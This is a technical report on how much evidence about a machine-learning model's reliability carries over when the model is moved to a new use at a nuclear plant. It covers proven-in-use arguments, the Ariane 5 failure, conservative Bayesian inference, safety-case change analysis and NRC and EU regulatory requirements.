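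A refinement uses labelled source data to choose a confidence cut-off so that the share of source cases above it equals the model's accuracy on that data. Developers then estimate target accuracy as the share of target cases above the same cut-off. This corrects for a model's general overconfidence in the source setting, but still assumes that confidence and correctness are related in the same way in the target setting, which nobody can check without target labels.

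Another approach compares two models. On a yes-or-no question, whenever they disagree exactly one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the share of cases on which they disagree:

$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 \ge D$$

Elen and colleagues' 2025 results show what comparing two models' outputs can reveal without labels. One of their two supervised networks flagged 262 of roughly 597 images from the large pipe, and the other flagged 451. They must have disagreed on at least 189 images, so their error rates had to add up to at least 32 percent. A company without labels would therefore have known that something was badly wrong, but not which network made most of the errors. The labels show that one network had an error rate of about 1 percent and the other about 31 percent, for a total of about 32 percent.

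Agreement between models is much less informative, because two models can make the same mistakes. If a second network had also labelled every image of the valve pipe "non-flaw", the two would have agreed perfectly while missing all 128 flaw images. An unsupervised method in the same study grouped the large pipe's images by similarity and separated flaws from sound metal without error, but the team needed the labels to confirm this.

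Even a perfect estimate of accuracy would be of little use for rare flaws. In the earlier example, weaker crack echoes raised a flaw detector's miss rate from 5 to 63 percent while its false-call rate stayed at 1 percent. If 10 images in 10,000 show a flaw, the detector's overall accuracy falls only from 99.00 to 98.94 percent. An estimate made without labels would have to be accurate to a few hundredths of a percentage point to show this change, and six extra false calls would lower accuracy by the same amount as six extra misses.

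## How much evidence from the old use still counts

Staging 299 fires takes months and cracked stainless-steel welds are scarce, so a plant with years of records from the old setting will want to count those records towards the new claim. It could count all of them, none of them, or only the parts it can justify.

### All, none or part

One reason to count all the evidence from the old use is that software doesn't wear out. A fire-detection model with fixed weights computes the same score from the same frame in its tenth year as in its first. Years of use also expose the model to situations that no test designer would have thought of, and any change to working software can introduce a fault. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls reviewing one such argument for the NRC between 2008 and 2010. A US company had argued that its software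 was suitable for new reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure.

The argument for counting none of the old evidence is that a failure rate depends on the inputs as much as on the model. The Oak Ridge network, trained with a 45-degree probe, failed to detect any flaws at 60 degrees, and the researchers could not explain why one other change of angle did not hurt its performance. If experts can't tell which differences matter to a network, their opinion that two settings are similar is weak evidence, and a complete new test does not depend on it.

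A model's record from its old use supports many separate claims, and moving the model affects some more than others. If video software ran for five years without crashing, that is still useful evidence when the software is moved to a cable room. Ignoring it uses test time on questions that already have answers, which leaves less for testing whether the software detects smouldering cables. The most sensible policy is therefore to count part of the record, provided that someone writes down why each part still applies and that a check could prove the reason wrong.

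### Proven in use under IEC 61508

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is a general standard for safety functions that electrical, electronic or programmable equipment performs. It grades them by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. Engineers normally have to develop the equipment by prescribed methods, but a "proven in use" argument can replace some of those requirements. A support page from the automation company Omron (2025) reprints the IEC's own explanation of the conditions:

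- The earlier conditions of use are the same as the new ones or sufficiently close to them.
- If they differ in any way, analysis and testing show that hidden design faults are unlikely enough for the required level.
- The claimed failure rates have a sufficient statistical basis, and the owner has collected failure data adequately.
- The assessment considers how complex and novel the equipment is, how much it reduces the risk and what happens if it fails.
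- The new system uses only those functions and interfaces that meet the requirements.

A proven-in-use argument can't replace the standard's rules on redundancy, calculating random hardware failure rates, or how the system behaves after it detects a fault. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the conditions for such an argument "very demanding". Among other things, the user needs a formal system that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, records of hours in use and firmware revisions, and evidence that the application is clearly comparable.

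The IEC (2000) also suggests, in the first edition of part 7 of the standard, how much history each level requires. For a function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, the figures at 95 percent confidence are 300 demands without a failure for level 1, 3,000 for level 2, 30,000 for level 3 and 300,000 for level 4. These figures come from the same zero-failure arithmetic as the sample sizes for staged fires. Users may add up experience from several sites, but only if the software version is identical, the inputs have a similar profile and there is an effective system for reporting failures.

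The workshop camera would have difficulty meeting any of these conditions. Suppose it has run for five years, or 43,800 hours, with no recorded failure. A fire detector acts on demand, so the relevant number is how many fires occurred in its view, which may be only two. If it missed a third fire and somebody put it out by hand, the miss may never have been recorded. The cable room also has a different input profile. If the developers fine-tuned the model for that room, even a perfect record would belong to a different version of the model.

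The IEC considers the statistical approach particularly suitable for operating systems, code libraries and compilers. A plant might therefore have a good proven-in-use case for the software that runs the model, even if it has no such case for the model itself.

Experts have also disputed the standard's conditions for ordinary software. Ladkin (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, reported that the German national committee found the criteria in the standard's 2010 edition inappropriate and that many of its maintainers were dissatisfied with them. The IEC (2016) later issued a separate technical specification, TS 61508-3-1, on reusing existing software in safety functions.

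### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. Software that had worked on its predecessor, Ariane 4, caused the failure. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces it to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Ariane 5 carried two of these systems with identical hardware and software, and their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

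One part of the software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight so that the crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, a feature they used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need this feature. The engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have common software. The board presumed they thought it unwise to change something that worked well.

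During those 40 seconds, the software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. The engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion might fail. They protected only four, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent and believed the other three either had physical limits or a large safety margin. For this variable, the belief was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast.

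The number exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. The backup unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

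More successful flights of Ariane 4, however many, would not have revealed the fault, because the rocket's trajectory kept the number safely below the limit. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 signals would have exposed it, but the project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's specification. In 1992 they also decided to leave the real units out of the full flight simulations, partly because they considered the units already qualified. The board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that qualification of the unit on its own, or its previous use on Ariane 4, had validated it for the new rocket.

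The accident is strong evidence against counting all of the old record, but it doesn't show that the record was worthless, since the problem was one variable in a range that nobody had tested. The engineers needed to know which values the old flights had covered, but the unit's specification did not state its operating limits. The board thought such a statement should be mandatory for critical equipment. Bounding conditions would serve the same purpose for a model.

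A neural network is harder to protect in this way because it has no single number above which it stops working. The Ariane software at least reported an error, whereas a fire model that receives a dim orange frame unlike any in its training data still returns a score, which may well mean "no fire".

### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to calculate how much of an automated vehicle's old operating record still counts when its operating context changes. The example is a vehicle that has driven through autumn and winter without a failure and will now drive in the same city in spring and summer.

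Let $X_A$ be the probability that the vehicle fails in a randomly chosen traffic scenario in the old setting, and $X_B$ the same probability in the new one. Both values are unknown. In Bayesian inference, an assessor describes beliefs about them with a probability distribution, called a prior, and updates it with the observed results. A complete prior for both values contains far more detail than anyone can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs about the values, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the lowest confidence that any of these priors gives.

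It is easiest to see how this works with the new setting alone. Suppose an assessor is 80 percent sure that $X_B$ is at most 1 in 10,000 and wants to claim that it is at most 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the 80 percent exactly at 1 in 10,000 and the other 20 percent just above 1 in 1,000, so that the unsafe vehicle is as hard as possible to tell from the safe one. A vehicle with failure probability $x$ gets through $n$ independent scenarios without failing with probability $(1-x)^n$. After 200 such scenarios, the confidence in the claim is

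$$\frac{0.8\times 0.9999^{200}}{0.8\times 0.9999^{200}+0.2\times 0.999^{200}} \approx 0.827$$

so 200 clean scenarios raise it from 80 to 82.7 percent.

To bring in the old setting, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use three statements:

$$\Pr(X_A\le\varepsilon)=\theta,\qquad \Pr(X_B\le\varepsilon)=\theta,\qquad \Pr(X_B\le X_A)=\phi$$

Two of them set the starting confidence $\theta$ that each failure probability is below a small value $\varepsilon$. The remaining one is the no-worse-than assumption, in which $\phi$ is the assessor's confidence that the new setting is at least as safe as the old. After $n_A$ old and $n_B$ new scenarios without a failure, the guaranteed confidence that $X_B$ is at most $p$ is

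$$C=\inf_{\text{priors}}\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(1-X_A)^{n_A}(1-X_B)^{n_B}\,\mathbf{1}\{X_B\le p\}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(1-X_A)^{n_A}(1-X_B)^{n_B}\big]}$$

where "inf" means the lowest value over all the priors that satisfy the three statements, and $\mathbf{1}\{X_B\le p\}$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

The example sets $\varepsilon$ to 1 in 10,000, $p$ to 1 in 1,000, $\theta$ to 0.8 and $\phi$ to 0.9. The $\phi$ value reflects an assumed fall in difficult scenarios from 14 percent in colder months to 9 percent in warmer ones. With 200 new scenarios, the reported confidence rises from 0.844 with no old scenarios to about 0.899 with 1,000, then levels off. According to the paper, those 1,000 old scenarios are worth about 120 new ones.

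### Checking the worst case

The reported confidence figures seem higher than the three printed statements allow. The prior in the following table satisfies all three statements. Each weight is the initial belief multiplied by the chance of no failures in 1,000 old and 200 new scenarios.

| Initial belief | Failure probability, old setting | Failure probability, new setting | Weight after the scenarios |
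|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.621 |
| 10% | 1 (always fails) | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 (never fails) | Just above 1 in 1,000 | 0.082 |
| 10% | Just above 1 in 1,000 | Just above 1 in 1,000 | 0.030 |

The confidence in the claim is 0.621 divided by the total of 0.733, or 0.847. The method uses the lowest value over all permitted priors, so the guaranteed confidence can't be higher than 0.847. Without the old scenarios, the same prior gives 0.827, as in the calculation for the new setting alone. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues omit the proof for brevity, so their figures may rest on a further assumption. The number of new scenarios that the old ones can replace is less affected, since reaching 0.847 with new scenarios alone would take about 160 more of them. On either calculation, an old scenario counts for a small fraction of a new one.

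Under this prior, confidence falls to 0.755 when there are 10,000 old scenarios instead of 1,000, which is lower than with no old scenarios. This happens because the prior gives a 10 percent probability to the vehicle never failing in the old setting but being unsafe in the new one. If that were true, the old record would always be spotless, so a longer spotless record makes it more probable. For the fire camera, a perfect record in the workshop could mean that the model is good or that the workshop was easy.

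Worst-case priors of this kind still count unless the assessor has given a reason to exclude them, even if nobody would hold such artificial beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) acknowledges that they are "degenerate", meaning that they put all the belief on a few points. An assessor who can justify more statements leaves fewer priors to consider, and as the statements come closer to specifying a complete prior, the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference.

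### Whether the method fits a moved model

The vehicle moves to milder conditions, but the cable room is dimmer than the workshop, its camera is further from the fire, and its fires start with less flame. Coarse-grained steel also hides crack echoes in more noise than carbon steel does. An assessor could hardly be 90 percent sure that either new setting is no worse than the old one, and the benefit of the old evidence disappears quickly as that confidence falls. At 80 percent, a prior with 60 percent of the belief on the first row of the table and 20 percent on each of the next two satisfies the statements and gives 0.765, so the 1,000 old scenarios can't raise the guarantee above the 0.827 available without them.

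A setting that people find easier may be harder for a network. For example, the Oak Ridge network trained on the valve pipe wrongly flagged nearly all the sound metal in the simpler thin plate. A comparison of how often difficult scenarios occur, like the one that supports $\phi$ in the vehicle example, assumes that engineers know which scenarios are difficult for the model.

The method also assumes that the system itself doesn't change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave cases where the software and the setting both change to future work. If the developers fine-tune the fire model, $X_A$ describes the old version and $X_B$ the new one. The no-worse-than assumption would then have to hold for both the change of room and the retraining, which makes it a strong assumption.

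The example's starting beliefs also don't fit, because they put 80 percent confidence in a failure probability below 1 in 10,000, and Idaho's model missed about 1 in 18 fire images in its own source setting. The formula also assumes that the old record contains no failures, so Idaho's test results could not go into it. In principle, conservative Bayesian inference can be applied beyond vehicles and to imperfect systems. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) mentions earlier work that used it to bound the reliability of a binary classifier, and a fire detector is a model of this type. But somebody would have to work out a version for a detector with known misses.

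A better candidate would be a move from this cable room to a second one with the same model, camera and type of cable, but brighter lamps and a shorter aisle. The engineers could use measurements to defend a high value of $\phi$. They would still need new tests, though somewhat fewer.

### ENIQ's allowance for earlier evidence

For ultrasonic inspection, ENIQ has a route that needs no such calculation. In a conventional qualification, inspectors can sometimes rely on previous evidence in the technical justification and skip the practical trials. ENIQ's guidance on machine learning says this may also be possible for a trained model, for example if it has already worked in similar settings and the inspectors can show that the data it receives have not changed.

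This condition is sensible because it concerns the model's inputs, not the name of the component or the plant. Two welds of the same design can return different signals if a contractor changes the gain, and two plants with different owners can produce nearly identical scans. The condition is also hard to satisfy, because the inputs include echoes from cracks and the new setting may not have supplied any. Inspectors can compare thousands of scans of sound metal from both settings, and check the probe, frequency, angle and software version. But if cracks return weaker echoes in the new setting, the miss rate can rise sharply even if the scans of sound metal match.

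For the flaw echoes, inspectors therefore need a physical argument that nothing between the probe and the crack has changed. That is plausible for a reactor's twin unit with the same weld design, steel specification and scanner, but not for cast pipes, whose grain structure varies even within a single pipe. A move from carbon steel to coarse-grained stainless steel fails the condition because the different metal changes the signal. After such a move, a plant cannot use the allowance and still has to run the practical trials.

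### Finding the claims that a move breaks

Plants and developers often set out their reasons for trusting a system in a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence. After a model is moved to new equipment, only some of the claims still hold, and in a large safety case the ones that no longer hold are easy to miss. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, built a prototype tool to search for them.

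One example is a driverless factory vehicle that uses a camera to brake for obstacles and moves from one shop floor to another. Its safety case is a tree, with the main claim at the top and the supporting evidence and assumptions at the ends of the branches. Engineers tag each assumption with terms such as "braking distance" and, where they can, write the assumption as a formula or a measurable quantity. When something changes, they search for the relevant tags, and a tool marks any evidence that has become invalid.

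One claim in the example is that false detections affect only performance, not safety, because the vehicle just stops for no reason. This holds if whatever follows the vehicle keeps a gap of at least its own braking distance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that trucks on the old floor travel at 1 metre per second, brake at 1 metre per second squared, and keep a gap of 1.5 metres. Their braking distance is $v^2/2a$, or 0.5 metres, so the claim holds. On the new floor, trucks with the same braking and gap travel at 2 metres per second and need 2 metres to stop. The claim is now false, even though the camera, the model and its false-detection rate are unchanged.

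If all the evidence remains valid, Cheng and colleagues would update the stored values and close the task, perhaps after repeating some tests in case the argument has gaps. If some evidence has become invalid, engineers try to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. If the argument no longer works in its present form, they have to rewrite it.

For the workshop camera, such a search might give the following results. The workshop records are invented.

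| Evidence from the workshop | What it can support in the cable room | What the plant has to show first |
|---|---|---|
| Five years without a software crash | The video software keeps running | The same version, with frame sizes, frame rates and workload within the old range |
| Few misses of open flames within 5 metres | The same claim for open flames | The same model, with light, camera and flame size within the tested limits |
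| One false alarm a month | Nothing | New footage from the room |
| Staff noticed every fire that the camera missed | Nothing | This can't be shown, because the room is empty for hours |
| A list of the fires that the camera missed | A choice of fires to stage first | Nothing |

People are most likely to overlook the claim about staff because it isn't about the model. In the workshop, a mediocre miss rate was tolerable because this claim held.

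When software changes, the IEC has engineers do an impact analysis. They identify which parts of the software the change affects, then decide whether to verify only the changed part again, all the affected parts or the whole system. This can save a lot of work for conventional software. But fine-tuning a network can change its output for any image, so the whole network has to be verified again. The analysis can save work only on the software around the network, such as the code that records the video.

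A search finds only what somebody has written down. On Ariane 5, the project partners had agreed on the reasoning for leaving some variables unprotected, but the volume of documents hid it from outside reviewers. A "trajectory" tag might have helped them find it. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board also recommended that reviewers look for implicit assumptions about the values that equipment supplies, and check them against the limits on its use. For a model, implicit assumptions are often about things that never varied in the old setting. For example, if every lamp in the workshop is white, nobody will think to tag a claim with "lamp colour". Engineers should therefore also check which claims depend on each influential parameter of the new room, including claims that have no tag for it.

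Somebody also has to have the authority to act on the result. In *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, Martyn replied to Ladkin by proposing that a safety assessor certify, after each failure or change, whether the safety case is still valid. If it isn't, the owner would have to make the system safe by other means or withdraw it from service until it meets the criteria again. In the cable room, the owner would have to send the fire watch back in.

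## What regulators and standards require when the use changes

A plant may need permission before it gives the model a new role, even if it can justify counting part of the old evidence. The documents that govern this are not equally binding. NRC regulations are law, and a plant must also obey the conditions in its operating licence. A technical standard binds a plant only where a regulation, licence or contract adopts it. The NRC's regulatory guides describe methods that its staff accept. Al Rashdan and colleagues explain that a guide becomes a requirement only if the plant commits to it during a review.

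### Changes that a US plant can approve itself

The general US rule on changes is section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59). It applies to the plant as described in its final safety analysis report, which sets out the design and the accidents that the plant can withstand. The owner keeps this report up to date. The owner may change the plant without a licence amendment only if the change meets none of a list of criteria and does not alter the technical specifications, which are the operating limits and required checks attached to the licence.

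The criteria include a more than minimal increase in either the frequency of an accident the report already covers or the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction. They also include creating the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any in the report, which could matter for a learned model. If a person on fire watch doesn't turn up, their signature is missing from the log, but a camera with a frozen picture can keep reporting "no fire". The owner would have to work out whether the existing safety analysis allows for a room being unwatched while everyone believes it is being watched.

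The plant's owner decides whether a change needs prior approval, but has to document the decision. Inspection guidance from the NRC (2001) describes a written evaluation of why approval wasn't needed and a summary report to the agency at least every 24 months. The NRC might therefore first read about a reused model two years after the plant started using it.

### One fire camera or many

Section 50.59 does not apply where another rule sets more specific criteria, as is usually the case for fire protection. US plants run their fire protection programmes under a standard licence condition. According to Al Rashdan and colleagues, this condition lets a plant change its programme without prior approval if the change does not harm its ability to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down in a fire. The plant must keep a safety evaluation on file for NRC inspectors.

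Al Rashdan and colleagues think that this evaluation could be fairly simple for one or a few cameras on carts or in suitcases, and that the plant would probably not need prior approval. The cameras would not have to meet the full nuclear quality rules unless the plant had committed to that in its licence documents. Deploying many cameras might affect the systems that protect safe shutdown, in which case the plant would need a more rigorous evaluation and probably the NRC's approval.

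The report gives no limit on the number of cameras. The number matters because 20 copies of one frozen model have the same blind spots, but location matters too. A single camera in a room that holds the cables of both sets of shutdown equipment could affect safety more than ten cameras in storerooms. Moving the portable unit from the workshop to the cable room therefore calls for a new evaluation, even though the plant still has only one camera.

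This view also assumes that the plant follows Appendix R, a set of prescriptive fire rules for reactors licensed before 1979. Since 2004, plants have been able to choose a risk-informed alternative based on NFPA 805, a standard from the National Fire Protection Association. Al Rashdan and colleagues excluded this alternative because its fire modelling might leave so few fire watches that automating them would hardly be worthwhile.

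### When the plant needs a licence amendment

The gauge-reading camera is subject to a stricter rule, even though it only reads dials. In the Idaho example, the technical specifications require operators to periodically compare the gauges of an emergency protection system. If a camera takes over that check, the plant must request a licence amendment because it has to change the basis on which it complies with its licence.

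The request has to describe both the system and how the developers built it. Reviewers look for redundancy, independence between channels, diversity with several layers of defence, and deterministic behaviour, meaning behaviour that is predictable and repeatable. A frozen network can be repeatable, since the same frame normally gives the same score, but it is much less predictable, because nobody can work out in advance what score an unfamiliar frame will get. Under eCFR's *§ 50.92 Issuance of amendment*, the NRC decides on an amendment using the considerations that govern a new licence, so far as they apply.

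A supplier who wants to sell the gauge reader to many plants can submit a topical report, which the NRC reviews once. Each plant's request then has to cover only what is specific to that plant. This is a sensible way to reuse evidence, as long as the shared report leaves out anything that varies between plants. It could cover the network design and the video software, while camera angles, reflections on the dials and the local miss rate belong in each plant's own request.

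National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes new hearing rules that generally put contested amendments on a 12-month track. The rules apply to proceedings that the NRC announces from 3 December 2026.

The ultrasonic flaw detector is regulated differently because it examines plant equipment without being part of it. Federal regulations adopt inspection codes from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, making them legally binding. A plant that wants to depart from a code can ask the NRC to authorise an alternative under 10 CFR 50.55a(z). It must show either that the alternative provides an acceptable level of quality and safety, or that following the code would cause hardship without a compensating gain. For a detector moved to coarse-grained steel, showing the first would require the kind of target-setting trials described earlier. The second would be hard to show if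 human analysts can already do the inspection.

### The proposed risk test

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to rewrite much of its reactor rulebook, following a presidential order of May 2025 (NRC, 2026). Two of the proposals concern section 50.59.

The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let a plant use numerical results from its probabilistic risk assessment to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in accident frequency or equipment malfunctions. These results would typically be the change in the yearly frequency of core damage and of large early releases of radioactivity. The plant would still have to preserve its safety margins and layers of defence, and all the other criteria in section 50.59 would remain.

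Applied to the cable-room camera, a simple version of the calculation is

$$\Delta F = \lambda\, q\,(m_{\text{camera}} - m_{\text{person}})$$

where $\Delta F$ is the change in the yearly frequency of core damage, $\lambda$ the yearly frequency of dangerous fires in the room, $q$ the chance that a missed fire leads to core damage, and the last two symbols the miss rates of the camera and the person. Suppose there is one such fire in 1,000 years, $q$ is 1 in 100 and a person misses 2 percent of fires. With the 5.6 percent miss rate from Idaho's test images, the increase is 3.6 in 10 million per year. If the camera really misses half the fires in this room, the increase is 4.8 in a million, or 13 times as much.

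All these inputs except Idaho's are invented, but the example shows that a plant can use a correct formula and still get a falsely reassuring result if it takes its miss rate from the source setting. The risk route makes a test in the target setting more important, because the result is proportional to the miss rate there, which only such a test can measure.

As a partial safeguard, the proposal requires that the risk assessment fully cover the change and that the NRC have accepted the plant's risk model in an earlier approved application. In 2021, Al Rashdan and colleagues reported that the industry and the NRC had not agreed on acceptable ways to represent digital systems and software in these assessments. A plant may therefore struggle to show that its risk model covers a neural network.

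The other proposal would let plants change the analytical methods in their safety reports without prior review if they follow an NRC-approved programme for checking models and simulations. It could cover a learned model that replaces a slow physics calculation, but not the fire camera, which is equipment, not a method of safety analysis. The NRC would still want a checking process tailored to each method, because a generic one could not handle the differences between reactors and physical conditions.

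These changes were still proposals in autumn 2026, and the existing criteria apply until a final rule takes effect. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) gives 31 August as the deadline for public comments. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, wanted the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

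The NRC has already finalized a narrower rule on reusing evidence. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that companies seeking commercial reactor licences may now submit analyses and test data from Energy and Defense department demonstration reactors. Critics feared that this would weaken civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently and that every safety requirement remained. Applicants must show how the old results apply to the new reactor, and a plant that reuses a model should have to do the same for the model's new use.

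### Quality assurance under Appendix B

If the cable-room camera counts as safety-related, the plant has to apply the quality assurance rules in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, which cover design, purchasing, manufacture and testing. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued these rules in 1970.

One requirement is independent verification. The people who check the design need their own technical judgement, management and budget, so that a project manager facing a deadline can't press them for a favourable report. Al Rashdan and colleagues mention an industry rule of thumb that good verification takes as much work as the original design.

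Having independent people check a learned model may not be enough, because they could test it on public images that overlap with its training data. Al Rashdan and colleagues suggest generating new images with another neural network or repeating the work with a different software package, but neither fully solves the problem. A network trained on the same public photographs will probably leave out the same kinds of fire, so its images may not provide an independent test. A different package may expose a programming error, but it can't reveal a gap in the data.

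The plant must also practise configuration management, which means controlling every version of the running code, the requirements, the test software, the test results and the development tools. Al Rashdan and colleagues add any public datasets and models that the developers used, because the owners of these datasets and models revise them from time to time. The developers should record the original version, protect it from unauthorised changes and track every change they make. If a dataset's owners later remove mislabelled images, the plant can then check whether its model was trained on them.

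A safety-related camera also has to work through the temperatures, humidity, radiation, earthquakes and electrical interference that the plant's designers assumed for its location. Its manufacturer may later stop making it. Al Rashdan and colleagues cite an industry estimate that about 20 percent of identifiable plant equipment is no longer on the market. For most equipment, a replacement with the same specifications will do, but a new camera can change the images enough that the model must be tested again, so a plant would do well to buy its spare cameras at the start.

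The NRC does not accept a numerical reliability goal as the only basis for approving a digital safety system, because no accepted method exists for measuring software reliability. Al Rashdan and colleagues report that standards the agency endorses call for at least 99 percent reliability in reactor protection systems. By the earlier sample-size calculation, detecting all of 299 staged fires would support that figure with 95 percent confidence. The plant needs both the test results and evidence of a disciplined development process. For a reused model, that process may have taken place years earlier at a company that was not considering nuclear safety.

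### Commercial-grade dedication

Nuclear plants often want to use items that were not made under Appendix B. Commercial-grade dedication is the procedure for accepting such an item for a safety role. The buyer first does a technical evaluation to establish what the item must do and which of its properties are critical for that, then checks that the delivered item has those properties.

A relay's critical properties might include its dimensions, switching voltage and switching speed, all of which an engineer can measure on a bench. Software also has properties that a bench test doesn't reveal, such as the likelihood of a rare fault, so the buyer has to examine how the supplier developed it. If the supplier's process was less rigorous than a nuclear one, the buyer has to compensate with extensive operating experience and, where necessary, more analysis, tests or inspections. The Idaho report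 refers to the Electric Power Research Institute's method for digital equipment, which the NRC approved in 1997, long before networks of this kind were common.

In the fire-watch example, Al Rashdan and colleagues would have the plant dedicate the cameras, the computers, and the model and its algorithm. The plant would dedicate the model and its algorithm even when developers build the model by retraining an existing network for the plant.

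The final check is easy for a pretrained network. The plant can prove that it has exactly the file it specified by calculating a checksum, a short number that changes if anything in the file changes. The technical evaluation is much harder, because no catalogue lists whether the network's features respond to thin smoke in orange light, and examining millions of parameters would not reveal it.

Investigating the development history may not help either. Suppose developers collected a public fire dataset from photo-sharing sites. An auditor can't inspect pictures that photographers have since deleted, interview volunteer labellers whose names nobody recorded, or consult lost notes on which images the developers rejected. Repeating the training would not reliably reproduce the original network, because even the same data and settings can produce one that makes different mistakes.

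This could be a regulatory problem as well as a practical one. For power plants, the definition in 10 CFR 21.3 excludes items that need inspection during design and manufacture because the buyer can't verify a critical characteristic afterwards. A strict reviewer might argue that a pretrained network is such an item, since the time to catch a bad label or a missing kind of fire was during training. A plant could answer that the miss rate in the cable room is what matters, and that it can measure this on the finished model. That answer is good for the kinds of fire the plant tests, but weaker for rare conditions outside the test, where an engineer would normally rely on knowledge of how the supplier designed the product.

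Operating experience could supply part of the missing evidence, but only within the limits that apply to any proven-in-use argument. For example, ten million downloads of a network show that many people found it useful, but not how often it missed a smouldering cable.

Al Rashdan and colleagues see an advantage in this work because a plant that has already controlled and verified the data used for retraining could apply the dedicated software to other uses. The plant could reuse its records, so it would not have to trace the images again or repeat the supplier audit. But the critical properties depend on the safety function and the surroundings, so each new use needs at least a new technical evaluation and a test of whatever that use changes.

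In its July proposal, the NRC acknowledges commenters' complaints that Appendix B does not explicitly address digital systems or software quality, and that many non-nuclear suppliers don't know it. A voluntary alternative, Appendix T, would add criteria for software and allow plants to match the rigour of the work to the risk. Only applicants building a repeat of a completed reactor design could use it, so it would not help operators of existing plants. Applicants would also have to show that the classification, design, manufacture and operation of equipment are unchanged from the reference plant. The NRC would then relax its oversight of suppliers because it could rely on what it had verified at the reference plant.

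### Where the nuclear regulators stand

None of these US rules was written for neural networks, and neither were the British and Canadian ones. In 2024 the three countries' nuclear regulators published a joint paper on artificial intelligence in nuclear applications. The joint paper is guidance and does not change any licence. *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025) reviews it for the Swedish radiation safety authority. The regulators concluded that agreed nuclear standards for AI were unlikely in the near future. Until they exist, "existing nuclear-specific standards remain a starting point", and developers also have to consider what makes AI different.

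Håkansson and Blackett also describe what each body planned next. The NRC intended to assess whether its guides and inspection procedures needed updating, and expected to examine systems more closely the less they relied on human oversight. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation was preparing guidance for its own inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets no binding rules for national plants, planned a technical document on the safety implications of AI for late 2024. It had also identified the need for a roadmap to guide regulators' research and positions on AI in power plants. Håkansson and Blackett warn that the lack of a clear licensing path may hold back uses in safety-critical areas.

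The same caution appears in IEC TR 63468, a 2023 technical report on AI in nuclear facilities. It focuses on non-safety uses because nuclear regulators had not yet established a framework. As a technical report, it contains no requirements.

In their account of regulation, Håkansson and Blackett mention no case of a regulator accepting a learned model to carry out a safety function. The nearest example so far is the qualified inspection at Sweden's Ringhals plant, where machine learning evaluated ultrasonic data. This is a significant step because the inspection supports a claim about safety equipment. It still differs from using a model as the only fire watch, because analysts can return to the stored ultrasonic data.

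NRC staff have been testing machine-learning models to understand them. In one experiment, Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring*, used a training simulator to imitate the pumps that circulate water through a boiling-water reactor. They trained one network on four hours of normal operation to recognise anything unusual, and another on 500 simulated examples of each of six malfunctions, all pump runaways or seal failures, to name the fault. Both networks received the same seven measurements, such as flow rates and seal pressures.

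The networks performed well on the faults within this scope. When Villarreal and colleagues then simulated a leaking heat-exchanger tube, both networks did worse because the seven measurements did not carry enough information about that fault. The room, pumps and sensors were unchanged, but the task had grown. An owner who adds a fault to a monitor's job therefore changes its use, even if no equipment moves. The experiment relied on a simulator, and the report sets no regulatory position, but it shows that NRC staff have encountered the problem directly.

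The NRC's new AI strategy concerns tools used inside the agency, so a plant can't cite it in support of a fire camera. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* describes plans to use AI to reduce administrative work for inspectors and reviewers.

### Changed purpose in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes a system's provider legally responsible for its compliance. The provider is normally the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name. Under Article 25, however, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system already on the market so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider, even if the model's parameters stay the same. If a plant bought the workshop camera as a convenience and then designated it as the safety monitor for a cable room, the plant could take over the manufacturer's legal duties.

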